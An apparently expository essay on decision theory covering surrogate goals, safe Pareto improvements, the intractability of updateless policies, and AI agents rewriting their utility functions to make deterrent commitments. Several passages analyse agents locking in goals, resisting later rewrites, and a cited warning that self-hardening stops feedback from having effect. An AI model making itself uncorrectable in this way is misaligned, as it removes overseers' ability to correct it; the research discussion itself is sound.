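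Safe Pareto improvements don't require new goals either. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider programs that read each other's code before acting. For example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its favorite slot, there is no meeting and both get 0. They can avoid this by using programs that first work out what their usual strategies would do and, if those clash, both switch to the third slot. Each program still bargains as hard as before, but a clash now leaves each side with 1 instead of 0.

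DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will want to use some program of this kind, provided they prefer it when expected utilities tie and are certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each player also prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any efficient agreement. If both players do so, neither ends up with less than that payoff. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each side, which the third slot provides.

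Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players agree in advance on what to do and how much to pay each other. In their version of Chicken, two players can dare or swerve. Both players get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would never normally do it.

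The players first commit to what each pair of words will trigger, then write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of playing directly. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each. If only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and receives 3 from player 1, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. With similar deals for the other two cases, every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the structure of the game and makes nobody worse off. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments led to substantially larger and more frequent improvements than earlier methods.

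An agent that can choose any policy may still wonder why it should take sphere threats as seriously as death threats when it could refuse both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda attributes a general form of this problem to Oesterheld. A change may leave everyone better off than under their default strategies, but some quite different strategy might be better still. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond by looking for changes that improve on any strategy the agents might start with. An updateless agent's best policy depends on its prior. If the prior implies that refusal deters nearly everyone, the agent should refuse both kinds of threat and use the surrogate goal only to redirect the few extorters who remain.

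However, even an updateless agent needs to rewrite its utility function if extorters check only what it cares about, for the same reason as the firm whose rival looked only at its goals. Extorters see that the agent would rather lose 20 than 100, so they expect it to pay and all threaten it. It would then lose 100 every time it refused, so the best it can do with its goals intact is to pay 20. If it visibly adds a dislike of giving in worth more than 80, extorters can see that it will refuse. If one in ten goes ahead anyway, the expected loss falls to 10, and a visible surrogate goal could bring it close to 0.

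### Green paperclips

Some agents make threats to gain something, but others simply want to do harm. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet hostile agents. The system visibly changes its utility function so that creating green paperclips causes it enormous harm. Hostile agents then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips, as the system originally wanted.

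Baumann had proposed a similar extension of surrogate goals, in which the agent comes to hate an outcome that is excellent by its original utility function. Carrying out a threat to cause that outcome would then benefit the agent by its original function. This variant seemed particularly brittle to him.

Suppose a hostile agent could either destroy 1,000 ordinary paperclips or make 1,000 green ones. One drawback of the changed goal is that the system will try to prevent green paperclips. If the agent makes the green ones, and the system melts down 400 of them and uses resources that could have made 300 ordinary ones, the result is still a net gain of 300 paperclips by the original utility function, instead of a loss of 1,000.

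This case gives an updateless agent a stronger reason to actually rewrite its utility function than ordinary blackmail does. An extorter cares about its victim's goals only because they affect whether the victim will give in, so a policy of acting as if the surrogate mattered can satisfy it. A hostile agent wants its victim to be worse off by the victim's own standards. Even if it predicts that the system will fight green paperclips as fiercely as if it hated them, it might still see that they do the system no harm. To benefit from this agent's hostility, the system must really come to hate green paperclips. Policy Fairness fails here, even though the hostile agent predicts behavior perfectly, because what that agent wants depends on the system's utility function.

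Whether changing the goal limits the harm also depends on the hostile agent's motive. If the agent wants the present system to suffer, it may not mind that an earlier version would have been pleased with the outcome. If it wants to defeat the original project of making paperclips, it will keep destroying them despite the change.

### Will threateners accept the substitute?

If a surrogate threat works as well as the original and costs the same to carry out, an extorter has no reason to prefer it. The agent could make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper to carry out, but this encourages threats. In the opening example, threatening is worthwhile if the extorter thinks the probability that the agent will pay is above 1/3. If carrying out the threat costs 9 instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 31%. Alternatively, the agent could give in less often to threats against its original goal.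 Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this can backfire if an extorter ignores the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, because the agent is then more likely to suffer the original harm.

Extorters also know things about their own costs that the agent doesn't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. Suppose harming the original goal costs every extorter 10, while the cost of attacking the surrogate varies among them, spread evenly between 6 and 14. Half of them will then prefer to attack the original goal. To redirect 90%, the agent would have to choose a surrogate that costs between 2.8 and 10.8 to attack, which lowers the average cost from 10 to 6.8 and makes threats more tempting. In his earlier essay, Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate whose cost to attack rises and falls with that of the original, perhaps a different surrogate for each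 situation.

An extorter may also doubt that the agent cares about the surrogate. Baumann replies that the extorter will then threaten the original goal, and the agent will respond as it always would have, so it is no worse off. But the agent has to announce its new goal early. Once Alice hates platinum spheres, she has a strong reason to keep this secret. Baumann suggests that AI systems could avoid this problem if others can simulate them accurately, or if their designers build in the surrogate from the start.

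A harder problem is that the surrogate may give power to people who had none before. Someone who could never credibly threaten Alice's life might easily obtain some platinum. A utility function that simply penalises spheres would make her vulnerable to anyone who can make one. Alice could instead adopt a policy of taking a sphere threat seriously only if the same person could have made the original threat. A utility function could include the same condition, but Alice would have to think of it before changing her goals.

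A changed agent may also want to change again. Yudkowsky objected that an agent that now cares about spheres has reason to protect them with another surrogate, and Baumann adds that it may want to delete the goal. He suggests that the agent could also come to value keeping its new utility function, though he admits this may not be satisfactory. An updateless agent that only acts as if it cared about spheres doesn't have this problem, because it never acquires a new goal that needs protection.

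The other side may worry that a surrogate goal will make the agent demand more, since failed negotiations would no longer do it any real harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda therefore considers requiring the agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part in the scheme. But it may be hard to verify what those demands would have been. The agenda asks whether an AI system could prove its good faith by actually adopting a surrogate goal and taking over the negotiations, since others might find the new goal easier to verify. If so, an updateless agent could have reason to rewrite its utility function even when the other side cares only about its policy, because the new goal would be the best available evidence of that policy.

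## Why can no real agent be fully updateless?

The dominance argument assumes that an updateless agent has already compared every policy, but even a small problem has a great many policies. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions. It could see any of 2^10 = 1,024 histories, so its policy is a table with 1,024 rows. Each row can hold either action, which gives 2^1,024 possible policies, or about 1.8 × 10^308, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

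With ten observations, the best policy is hard to find but easy to store, since its 1,024 yes-or-no entries fit into 128 bytes. With a hundred, even storing it is impossible, because the table would have about 1.3 × 10^30 rows. An updating agent has much less to do, because it waits until it knows which history has occurred and then compares two actions.

### What structure can save

No sensible agent would check policies one at a time. If the payoff after each history depends only on what the agent does after that history, the agent can choose its action for each history separately, and 2,048 evaluations are enough. But an updating agent would do just as well in such a problem.

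When an action in one row affects payoffs elsewhere, the number of evaluations the search needs depends on how many rows affect each other. If the rows fall into 128 separate groups of eight, the agent can fill each group in 256 ways, so it needs 128 × 256 = 32,768 evaluations. If symmetry makes the expected payoff depend only on how many rows contain "pay", the agent has just 1,025 totals to compare.

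Other problems have no known shortcut. In one example, an examiner has a list of 400 conditions, each about three of 100 numbered items, such as "yes to item 7, or no to item 12, or yes to item 60". The examiner draws a condition at random and asks the agent about that condition's three items one at a time, erasing the agent's memory after each answer. The agent wins if at least one answer matches the condition. It knows the whole list but never learns which condition the examiner drew.

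A policy for this game has only 100 rows, one for each item, and a policy that always wins must satisfy all 400 conditions. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 policies, so checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Finding a policy that always wins is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. But a mediocre policy is easy to find. An agent that tosses a coin for each answer loses only when all three answers are wrong, so it wins 7/8 of the time.

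Waiting to work out each row until it comes up doesn't help. If the agent had a quick way to find the best policy's answer for any single row, it could use that method 100 times in advance and have the whole policy.

### What the hardness results cover

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for satisfiability and thousands of similar problems. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

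The examiner's game is hard because the agent forgets. In game theory, an agent has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it once knew or did, and *imperfect recall* otherwise. In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo studied two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They gave a fast method for finding the best strategies when both players have perfect recall, and proved that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall, as Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen recount in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*.

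Hansen and colleagues extended the hardness result to a single player in a game without chance moves. Their proof uses a game much like the examiner's, except that the player's own randomised opening moves select the condition. The difficulty comes from randomising, because the best policy without randomness is easy to find in these games. The best random policy may even require irrational probabilities. In one of their examples, a player who chooses "left" with probability p has an expected payoff of −2p³ − (1 − p)³, which is highest when p is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

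In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the problem closest to the updateless agent's task. They examine how hard it is to find the policy with the highest expected utility, as calculated before the game begins, which is also what UDT 1.1 looks for. They point out that software can easily have imperfect recall. The same program may run on many devices that don't share memories. Another agent may simulate a program before dealing with it, and the real program won't remember the simulation.

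Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. This holds even if the agent has only two actions for each observation, never meets the same observation twice, and plays a game of at most four moves, such as the examiner's draw followed by three answers. But an agent with perfect recall can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree.

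Getting arbitrarily close to the best policy is hard too. No general method can come within any chosen margin of the best payoff in time polynomial in the size of the game and the inverse of the margin, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which few researchers expect. This holds even for a policy with a single row, because that row may have to contain a mixture of many actions. The result leaves open whether an agent could quickly reach some fixed, rough level of accuracy.

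The agent could settle for a policy that it can't improve by changing one row, but such a policy can be worse than the best one. In another example from the same paper, the agent chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it faces the same choice again and can't tell that it has already made it. A later decision offers X or Y. The sequence L, R, X is worth 5, the sequence R, Y is worth 1, and everything else is worth nothing. The best policy is to toss a fair coin between L and R each time and then choose X, which is worth 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 on average. Always choosing R and then Y is worth only 1, but no change to a single row improves it.

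A policy passes a weaker test if the agent would not gain by changing one decision while keeping all its others the same, including any it makes on the same observation. Always choosing C, with X for the later decision, passes this test and is worth 0. Even policies that pass the weaker test can be hard to find, because the search is as hard as a large family of local-search problems with no known fast method.

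Besides forgetting, limited observation can make the best policy hard to find. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies an agent that acts step by step in a world that changes partly at random. Fast methods can find the best policy if the agent always sees the full state of the world. If it sees nothing, the problem is as hard as satisfiability. If it sees part of the state, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder.

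They also found that in the partly observed case, an agent most likely can't carry out the best policy efficiently even after unlimited preparation. So giving an early self endless time to plan wouldn't solve the problem, because the later self might not be able to use the plan quickly enough.

Planning perfectly in such a world can be hard even for an agent with perfect recall. The fast methods for games with perfect recall are fast relative to the size of the full tree of histories, and a short description of a partly observed world can generate a tree exponentially larger than itself. Updating agents that plan perfectly face the same difficulty, because in these worlds the best policy by the prior is also the best after updating.

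The agent might consider only policies short enough to store. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this makes the search somewhat easier in theory, but it is still intractable as far as anyone knows. Even calculating the expected reward of a single small policy is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

These results all concern the hardest cases, and real problems may be easier. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) notes that a fast method exists for a single agent that may forget its own actions but never what it has learned from chance, as in the game with the red and green buttons. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) relates difficulty to the amount of private information that remains once everything public is known. In four-player poker with two teams of two, its measure of this is at most 2,652, because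 each of the two teammates can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards. That is far smaller than the number of possible histories, though the running time still grows exponentially with the measure. A bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computing power, may therefore find the best policy for many problems it meets, but UDT 1.1 requires one policy that covers all of them.

### Trusting a more capable later self

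So far, the agent has been able to list its possible observations. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on updateless decision theory for bounded agents, distinguishes *plannable* observations from *unplanned* ones. An agent can decide in advance how to respond to a plannable observation. An unplanned observation is one for which it couldn't or didn't write a row in its table.

The agent's own thinking produces many observations that it can't plan for. Demski and colleagues suggest that if an agent's beliefs change as it computes, its policy should assign an action to every complete set of beliefs it might come to hold. With only 100 beliefs, each given a probability rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 11^100 possible sets, or about 10^104. In the model of reasoning they use, a statement that lists all the agent's current probabilities is far longer than any statement the agent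 has assigned a probability to.

Suppose an agent expects to become a much stronger chess player. It can't predict the move its later self would make in every position, since if it could, it would already play that well. But it can be confident that its later self will win most games, because it knows that self will want to win and will search further ahead. The Vingean Principle calls for this kind of trust, which rests on general grounds, such as the later self's goals and way of making decisions, rather than on a forecast of each choice.

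A real agent's policy must therefore contain rows like "on seeing this, think it over and do what seems best". For an updateless agent, that instruction is incomplete. If the later self uses everything it has learned to judge its options, it will refuse to pay Omega and will do nothing after a raid. If it must first find the policy that is best under the original prior, it faces the same impossible search as before. The early self has to decide how its later self may use new knowledge without knowing what that knowledge will be.

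### Letting a small reasoner choose

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposes that an agent choose a policy early in its reasoning and apply it at the end. Suppose the agent has time for n steps of reasoning before it acts. It first reasons for a much smaller number of steps, f(n). One of Demski's examples is log(n), which is about 20 for a million steps if the logarithm is base 2. The agent then uses the beliefs it has so far to pick the program that looks best from a limited set. Each program takes the agent's beliefs after all n steps as input and returns an action. The agent finishes its reasoning and runs the chosen program on its final beliefs.

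This helps in a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. An open box always contains $1,000. The agent has so much computing power that it can rerun the predictor's calculation and learn what is in the closed box. It then has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so it takes both boxes. The predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

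With policy selection, the early reasoner picks the program "take only the closed box, whatever I find out later" before it can tell what the predictor will do. The predictor has enough computing power to rerun this early reasoning, so it fills the box, and the agent gets $1 million. The agent benefits from fixing its response while its reasoning is still simple enough for the predictor to rerun.

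Wei Dai had the idea for UDT2, an earlier proposal of this kind, in 2011. He started from a prisoner's dilemma, described in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, between two updateless agents, one of which has vastly more computing time. This larger agent is likely to simulate the smaller one while working out the consequences of its options, and once it knows the smaller agent's answer, it defects. If the smaller agent foresees this, it has no reason to cooperate either. The larger agent would do better if a small early version of itself had already chosen a policy such as "cooperate if the other agent does". Demski considered policy selection easier to define precisely than UDT2, but described it as only mostly updateless, with f determining how updateless it is.

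An agent that uses policy selection gives up any policy whose value the early reasoner can't recognise. The early beliefs are close to arbitrary if f(n) is too small, but the early reasoner may already know what the predictor did if f(n) is too large. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose f.

In the comments on Demski's post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the start and settle its response immediately. Demski replied that the agent's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo later suggested that an even earlier reasoner could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto answered that each extra level protects the agent from learning too much too soon, but also gives more power to the reasoner most likely to make silly decisions. He thinks nobody can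 remove this trade-off in general, because the agent would already have to know which information to take into account.

Choosing a better f may not fix every failure. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. But if the agent crosses as a random experiment, rather than because crossing looked best, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski uses Löb's theorem to sketch a proof that, for any f that keeps growing, the agent will eventually conclude that crossing always leads to 0 and will then cross only as an experiment. He hadn't checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. If the proof works, an agent could get 10 instead of 5 if, before finding the argument against crossing, it bound itself to cross.

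The chosen policy also stays in force even if the later reasoner discovers a better one. Demski expects that a good program could often handle this without self-modification, by looking up what the later reasoner thinks the better program would do and doing that. But this requires the early reasoner to have picked such a program. If it picked a cruder one, it would have benefited from a more flexible way to steer its later self through situations it couldn't describe, and changing its utility function might provide one.

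### Slower learning and shorter plans

Soto prefers a variant he calls slow-learning policy selection, in which the small reasoner keeps learning, but much more slowly than the large one. If the small reasoner favors paying Omega, the large one will follow that policy for a long time, until the small reasoner learns enough to change its mind. Soto thinks this describes real agents much better than full updatelessness does. He sees the human urge for retribution as a local, imperfect form of updatelessness.

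An agent of this kind is updateless only temporarily. Suppose its small reasoner takes in new information only once every 100 days, and has just done so. Omega announces the $10 and $100 version of counterfactual mugging today and tosses the coin tomorrow. If Omega asks for the $10 in 30 days, the small reasoner still doesn't know how the coin landed, and the agent pays. If Omega asks in 150 days, the small reasoner has learned that the coin landed heads, and the agent refuses. Omega foresees this refusal and would pay nothing on tails, so the deal is worth $0 to the agent today instead of $45. The agent would therefore gain from any commitment to pay that costs less than $45.

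Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, has suggested that an agent should decide from somewhat less knowledge than it has, and apply the resulting policy only to the medium-term future. UDT 1.1, by contrast, decides from very little knowledge and applies its policy forever. Nesov worries about commitment races in games like Chicken, where each side wants to decide first and force the other to respond. An agent that decides earlier knows less when it decides. It still has to be able to compute its policy, and others have to be able to anticipate that policy, so it has a reason not to decide too early.

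A shorter plan is not enough when a counterpart cares about what the agent will do after the plan ends. In the deterrence game, suppose the agent retaliates with sanctions, which deter the attacker only if they will last eight years, but the agent's plans cover five. The attacker expects the agent to drop the sanctions when it makes its next plan, because by then the agent will take the raid as given. So the attacker raids, and the agent gets 4 instead of 10. Before the raid, a commitment to keep the sanctions for all eight years would be worth up to 6 to the agent. It could commit by signing a treaty or by changing its utility function so that its later self values keeping the sanctions.

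An agent that decides from modestly less knowledge than it has faces a different problem, which a further commitment can't solve. If the knowledge it decides from already includes the result of Omega's toss, the agent is in the same position as an updating agent that has seen heads, and has no reason to commit to paying.

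## Is a rewritten utility function a good substitute for a policy too costly to compute?

An agent that can't write a policy row for every possible raid could instead add one term to its utility function. That term would then have to produce sensible behavior in situations the agent never considered when writing it.

The revenge term in the deterrence game would often fail to do this. It adds 3 points for retaliating, which works when peace is worth 10, sitting still after a raid is worth 4 and retaliating is worth 2. If all the stakes were five times higher, retaliating would be worth 10 points less than sitting still, so the changed agent would sit still and the attacker would raid. If they were five times lower, the changed agent would score a raid followed by revenge at 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 and peace at only 2, so it would provoke raids. A better term would add half the damage the raid did,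 which is 3 points in the original game, 15 in the larger one and 0.6 in the smaller one. In each case the agent would retaliate if raided but would still prefer peace.

The improved term doesn't list attackers, weapons or dates, so the agent could write it before anyone had invented the weapon used in the raid. The agent's later self works out who attacked, how much damage they did and which responses are possible, using knowledge the earlier self didn't have.

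Some dangers can take endless forms, so no list could cover them all. In Pascal's mugging, someone demands resources and threatens an astronomical harm that they almost certainly can't inflict. If a paperclip maximiser thinks there is a 10^−12 chance that a mugger can destroy 10^20 paperclips, its expected loss from refusing is 10^8 paperclips, so it would hand over anything worth less than that. The mugger can always come back with a new story and a larger number. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system could protect itself by changing its utility function, for example by placing a high value on revenge against such muggers, or by no longer caring about the unlikely harms they threaten.

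Economists have used a similar idea to explain why people want the things they do. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why evolution didn't give us a utility function that counts only offspring. They answer that natural selection and the individual have different information. Our long evolutionary history has established that food is good for us, but only the individual knows where to find food today. If the utility function already values food, an individual who maximises it using local information can make the best choice. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, had argued that an individual with the right utility function can adapt quickly to unfamiliar odds with a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities.

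Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's account ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary work. The analogy is also limited because a later self can usually remember what its earlier self knew, so it doesn't need a new goal to pass on that information. But it can no longer influence whether the raid happens, so it has lost its earlier self's reason to retaliate, which the new goal has to replace.

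A short term can't produce every policy, either. Everitt and colleagues showed how to turn any policy into a utility function, but that function must contain the whole table of actions, so it would save nothing. With ten yes-or-no observations and two actions, there are 2^1,024 policies but only 2^1,000 terms exactly 1,000 bits long, so such terms can produce at most about one policy in 17 million. Most of the rest have no pattern and are probably useless, but the rest may include the best policy.

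### The price of a crude term

Some attackers will raid no matter what they expect the agent to do. They may have misjudged the agent, or a machine may have launched the attack by accident. Let e be the share of potential attacks that nothing can deter. If the agent retaliates against one of these attacks, it loses 2 and achieves nothing.

The full policy is to retaliate against attackers that the agent could have deterred and sit still after any other raid. With the revenge term, the agent retaliates against everyone. Their values by the original utility function are:

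```
full policy      10(1 − e) + 4e  =  10 − 6e
revenge term     10(1 − e) + 2e  =  10 − 8e
no commitment                        4
```

| Share that nothing can deter | Full policy | Revenge term | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4 |

The revenge term gains 2e fewer points than the full policy, but it is better than no commitment as long as e is below 3/4. When e is 0.1, the term gains 5.2 points and the full policy gains 5.4, so computing the full policy is worthwhile only if it uses up less than 0.2 points more than writing the term does. When e is 0.5, the term gains 2 points and the full policy gains 3. An agent unsure of e can use its average estimate, because all the values in the table are linear in e.

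The agent could try to recover the missing 2e by exempting attackers that nothing could have deterred. But ordinary attackers would then have a reason to pose as undeterrable. If the pretence works with probability m, the chance of retaliation falls to 1 − m, which is too low to deter an ordinary attacker when m is above 0.4. Suppose m is 0.5, e is 0.1 and the agent always recognises attackers that really are undeterrable. Ordinary attackers now raid, and the agent averages 3 against them, because it retaliates half the time and does nothing the other half. Overall it gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1, which is worse than having no commitment. The full policy has the same weakness, because its value of 10 − 6e assumes that the agent can tell the two kinds of attacker apart.

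### Rules, contracts and successors

An agent can also commit to future behavior by storing a rule, signing a contract that an outsider enforces, or building a successor for one purpose.

| | Cost to write | Reach | What others need to check | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | Low for one situation, high for many | Situations that fit its wording | The rule, and whether the agent obeys it | Easy, unless the agent locks the rule |
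| Outside contract | Negotiation and a fee | Whatever the enforcer can observe | The terms and the enforcer's reliability | Requires the enforcer's consent |
| Changed utility function | Low if the goal has a short description | Everything the later self decides | The new goal, and whether it will last | Hard, because the later self will resist |
| Purpose-built successor | The cost of building another agent | Whatever the builder lets it control | The successor's design and who can alter it | Depends on whether the builder keeps a switch |

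A narrow rule such as "if raided, cut off trade" is useless against an attacker that doesn't trade. But the agent could store a broader rule, "if raided, do what an agent with the revenge term would do". This rule covers the same cases as the revenge term and uses the later self's knowledge in the same way, without changing the utility function. The rewrite has an advantage only if the later self might disobey the rule, or if others respond to goals and ignore rules. An updating self that reconsiders its rules will drop this one after a raid, because following it then would leave the agent 2 worse off, whereas a self that itself values revenge has no reason to stop retaliating.

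With a contract, others don't have to inspect the agent's internals. Suppose the agent agrees to forfeit 3 to an outsider if it fails to retaliate. After a raid, doing nothing is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and retaliating is worth 2, so the agent retaliates without any change to its goals.

However, once the raid has happened, both parties to the contract can gain by cancelling it. If the agent retaliates, it gets 2 and the outsider gets nothing. If the agent pays 1 to be released and then sits still, it gets 3 and the outsider gets 1. An attacker who foresees this deal isn't deterred, so a contract works only if its enforcer won't sell a release. An agent whose rewritten utility function includes the revenge term wouldn't want to buy one, because it values being released at 3 and retaliating at 5.

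The agent could instead put a separate program in charge of retaliation and keep its original goals for everything else. This limits the damage from a badly written term, because a program that overvalues revenge can't provoke raids if it controls only the agent's response to them. Others may also find a small program easier to check than the whole agent.

But once a raid has happened, an updating builder would gain 2 by switching the program off. The builder doesn't trust its successor, in the sense that Demski and colleagues use. It therefore has to give up control in advance, in a way the attacker can see. An updateless builder would leave the program running, but it needs the program only if others can't read or predict its own policy.

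A contract or a special-purpose successor may be enough to handle a narrow danger such as a raid, and either puts less at risk than changing the goals behind every later decision. Changing the utility function makes more sense when the danger could come up in almost anything the agent does. For example, an agent that wants to become trustworthy in all its dealings can't easily rely on a contract or a special-purpose successor for that.

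### Modifying oneself with limited judgment

Everitt and colleagues' theorem, that an agent which foresees the consequences will modify itself only in harmless ways, assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when an agent falls short of this. They kept the same model, in the version where the agent picks its next policy at every step, and considered four kinds of imperfect agent:

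- An *ε-optimizer* makes choices whose expected value is up to ε below the best.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent optimises perfectly, but for a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent optimises perfectly, but its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε.
- An *impatient* agent optimises perfectly, but discounts the future too heavily.

Tětek and colleagues measured how much an agent loses from step t onwards, compared with the best it could still do at that point. They valued this loss as of step t, without discounting it back to the start.

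The ability to self-modify doesn't raise the maximum loss for the last three kinds of agent, and that maximum doesn't grow over time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, a misaligned agent can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 out of a possible 10, and an ignorant agent at most about 1.65. These agents optimise perfectly, so they never make a change that looks harmful given their almost correct knowledge.

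An ε-optimizer that can self-modify may lose much more. The bound on its loss at step t is

```
min( ε / γ^(t−1),  1 / (1 − γ) )
```

With the same numbers, the bound is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, the most the agent could still earn. The bound rises faster with heavier discounting, and with γ = 0.5 it reaches its maximum at step 9.

The proof uses the fact that a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when judged from step 1. An ε-optimizer may accept a plan that is up to ε worse than the best, judged from its current step, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). For example, the agent could adopt a series of policies that earn 1 per step for 66 steps and nothing after. Judged from step 1, this is only about 0.0096 worse than the best plan, which is within the agent's tolerance of 0.01. At step 67, an ε-optimizer that doesn't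 self-modify would still choose a plan within ε of the best, but the modified agent has already replaced the policy that would have done so.

Changes that cause a disaster only in rare circumstances can get through in the same way. If a modification ruins the agent after an observation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, and this lowers its utility by 9, the expected loss is only 0.009.

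This is a problem for an agent that wants a substitute for a policy it can't compute. Such an agent is likely to choose imperfectly, and imperfect choice is the only one of the four weaknesses that self-modification can make worse over time. Knowing about its own errors may not help the agent much, because in Tětek and colleagues' model any reasoning about those errors can be wrong by the same amount.

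But these results are worst-case bounds, so a particular agent may do better. Tětek and colleagues also keep the assumption that self-modification has no direct effect on the world, so their model includes the risks of a rewrite but not any benefit from deterrence. The total loss is still at most ε when judged from the start by the agent's own discounted utility function. A rewrite that gains 5.2 through deterrence would easily make up for a loss of 0.01. The later losses matter more if the agent cares about the distant future and discounts it only to make planning easier, which Tětek and colleagues think is the likely reason for discounting.

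### A part that no longer learns

The agent can't rely on experience to correct a bad rewrite because, as Demski and colleagues pointed out, it never sees all the consequences of a permanent change.

In the deterrence game, the evidence the agent sees is also misleading. When the revenge term works, there is no raid, and the agent can't tell whether the attacker would have stayed at home anyway. It sees raids only from attackers it can't deter, and by its original function, retaliating against each of them leaves it 2 worse off than sitting still. Judging only from the raids it saw, the agent would conclude that the term had only done harm, even if e were 0.1 and the term gained it 5.2 on average. Trying out the term for a year would not help much, because an attacker that knew about the trial could wait until it was over.

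*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an AI system that edits itself to improve its immediate performance may also undermine the conditions it needs for later learning. If it hardens itself against future updates, feedback no longer has any effect.

Richard Ngo has suggested thinking of an agent as a group of subagents that vote on its decisions. The agent makes a commitment by stopping just one of them from learning while letting it keep its vote. Ngo measures the downside by how often that subagent votes stupidly and how much memory it takes to store. He expects the memory use to be small because he assumes that agents will become much smarter over time.

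The revenge term fits this picture well. It gives the wrong answer in a share e of potential attacks and loses 2 each time, which gives the 2e in the earlier calculation. The rest of the agent keeps learning and can override the term when retaliation would lose more utility than the term adds. If the agent replaced its whole utility function, no part of it could override the new goal.

Ngo sees something similar in people. Evolution gave us a strong, persistent fear of death, and someone who becomes very angry at a certain kind of mistreatment is harder to mistreat in that way. He suggests that trauma is evolution's way of implementing updateless decision theory. He adds that trauma is far from optimal, and that updateless commitments are too, because agents make them before they can work out better alternatives. The comparison makes it plausible that an agent could hold a fixed motive while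 the rest of it continued to learn, though it doesn't show that such commitments benefit people on balance.

### How two good deals can reverse a goal

A series of rewrites can defeat an agent's original goal even if each one looks good when the agent makes it. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser build trust by each adopting half of the other's goal, so that they share one utility function. They then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The quantities in the table are invented.

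| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the shared function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Alliance, no threat | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alliance fights the third system | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Alliance gives in | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The alliance raises the expected number of paperclips from 30 to 50, so the paperclip maximiser has good reason to join. When the threat comes, giving in is worth 50 and fighting 20 under the shared utility function, so the maximiser gives in. Under its original function, giving in is worth nothing and fighting is worth 20. Having agreed to both changes to its utility function, it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

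An ideal updateless agent would have used its original utility function to decide in advance how to respond to such a threat. The paperclip maximiser didn't foresee the third system, and its new function contained nothing to protect the old goal from a second change.

Miller and colleagues suggest building this protection into the first rewrite, with the agent giving itself an enormous penalty for any later rewrite that left it worse off by its original function. If it did the same at every rewrite, it would change its goals only when the change left it no worse off by any of its past functions. The paperclip maximiser would then refuse the third system's demand and keep its 20 paperclips.

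*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, calls for a similar safeguard. It argues that people must be able to test a system's standards independently of the rule the system is revising. The survey treats it as an open question whether such standards survive repeated revisions.

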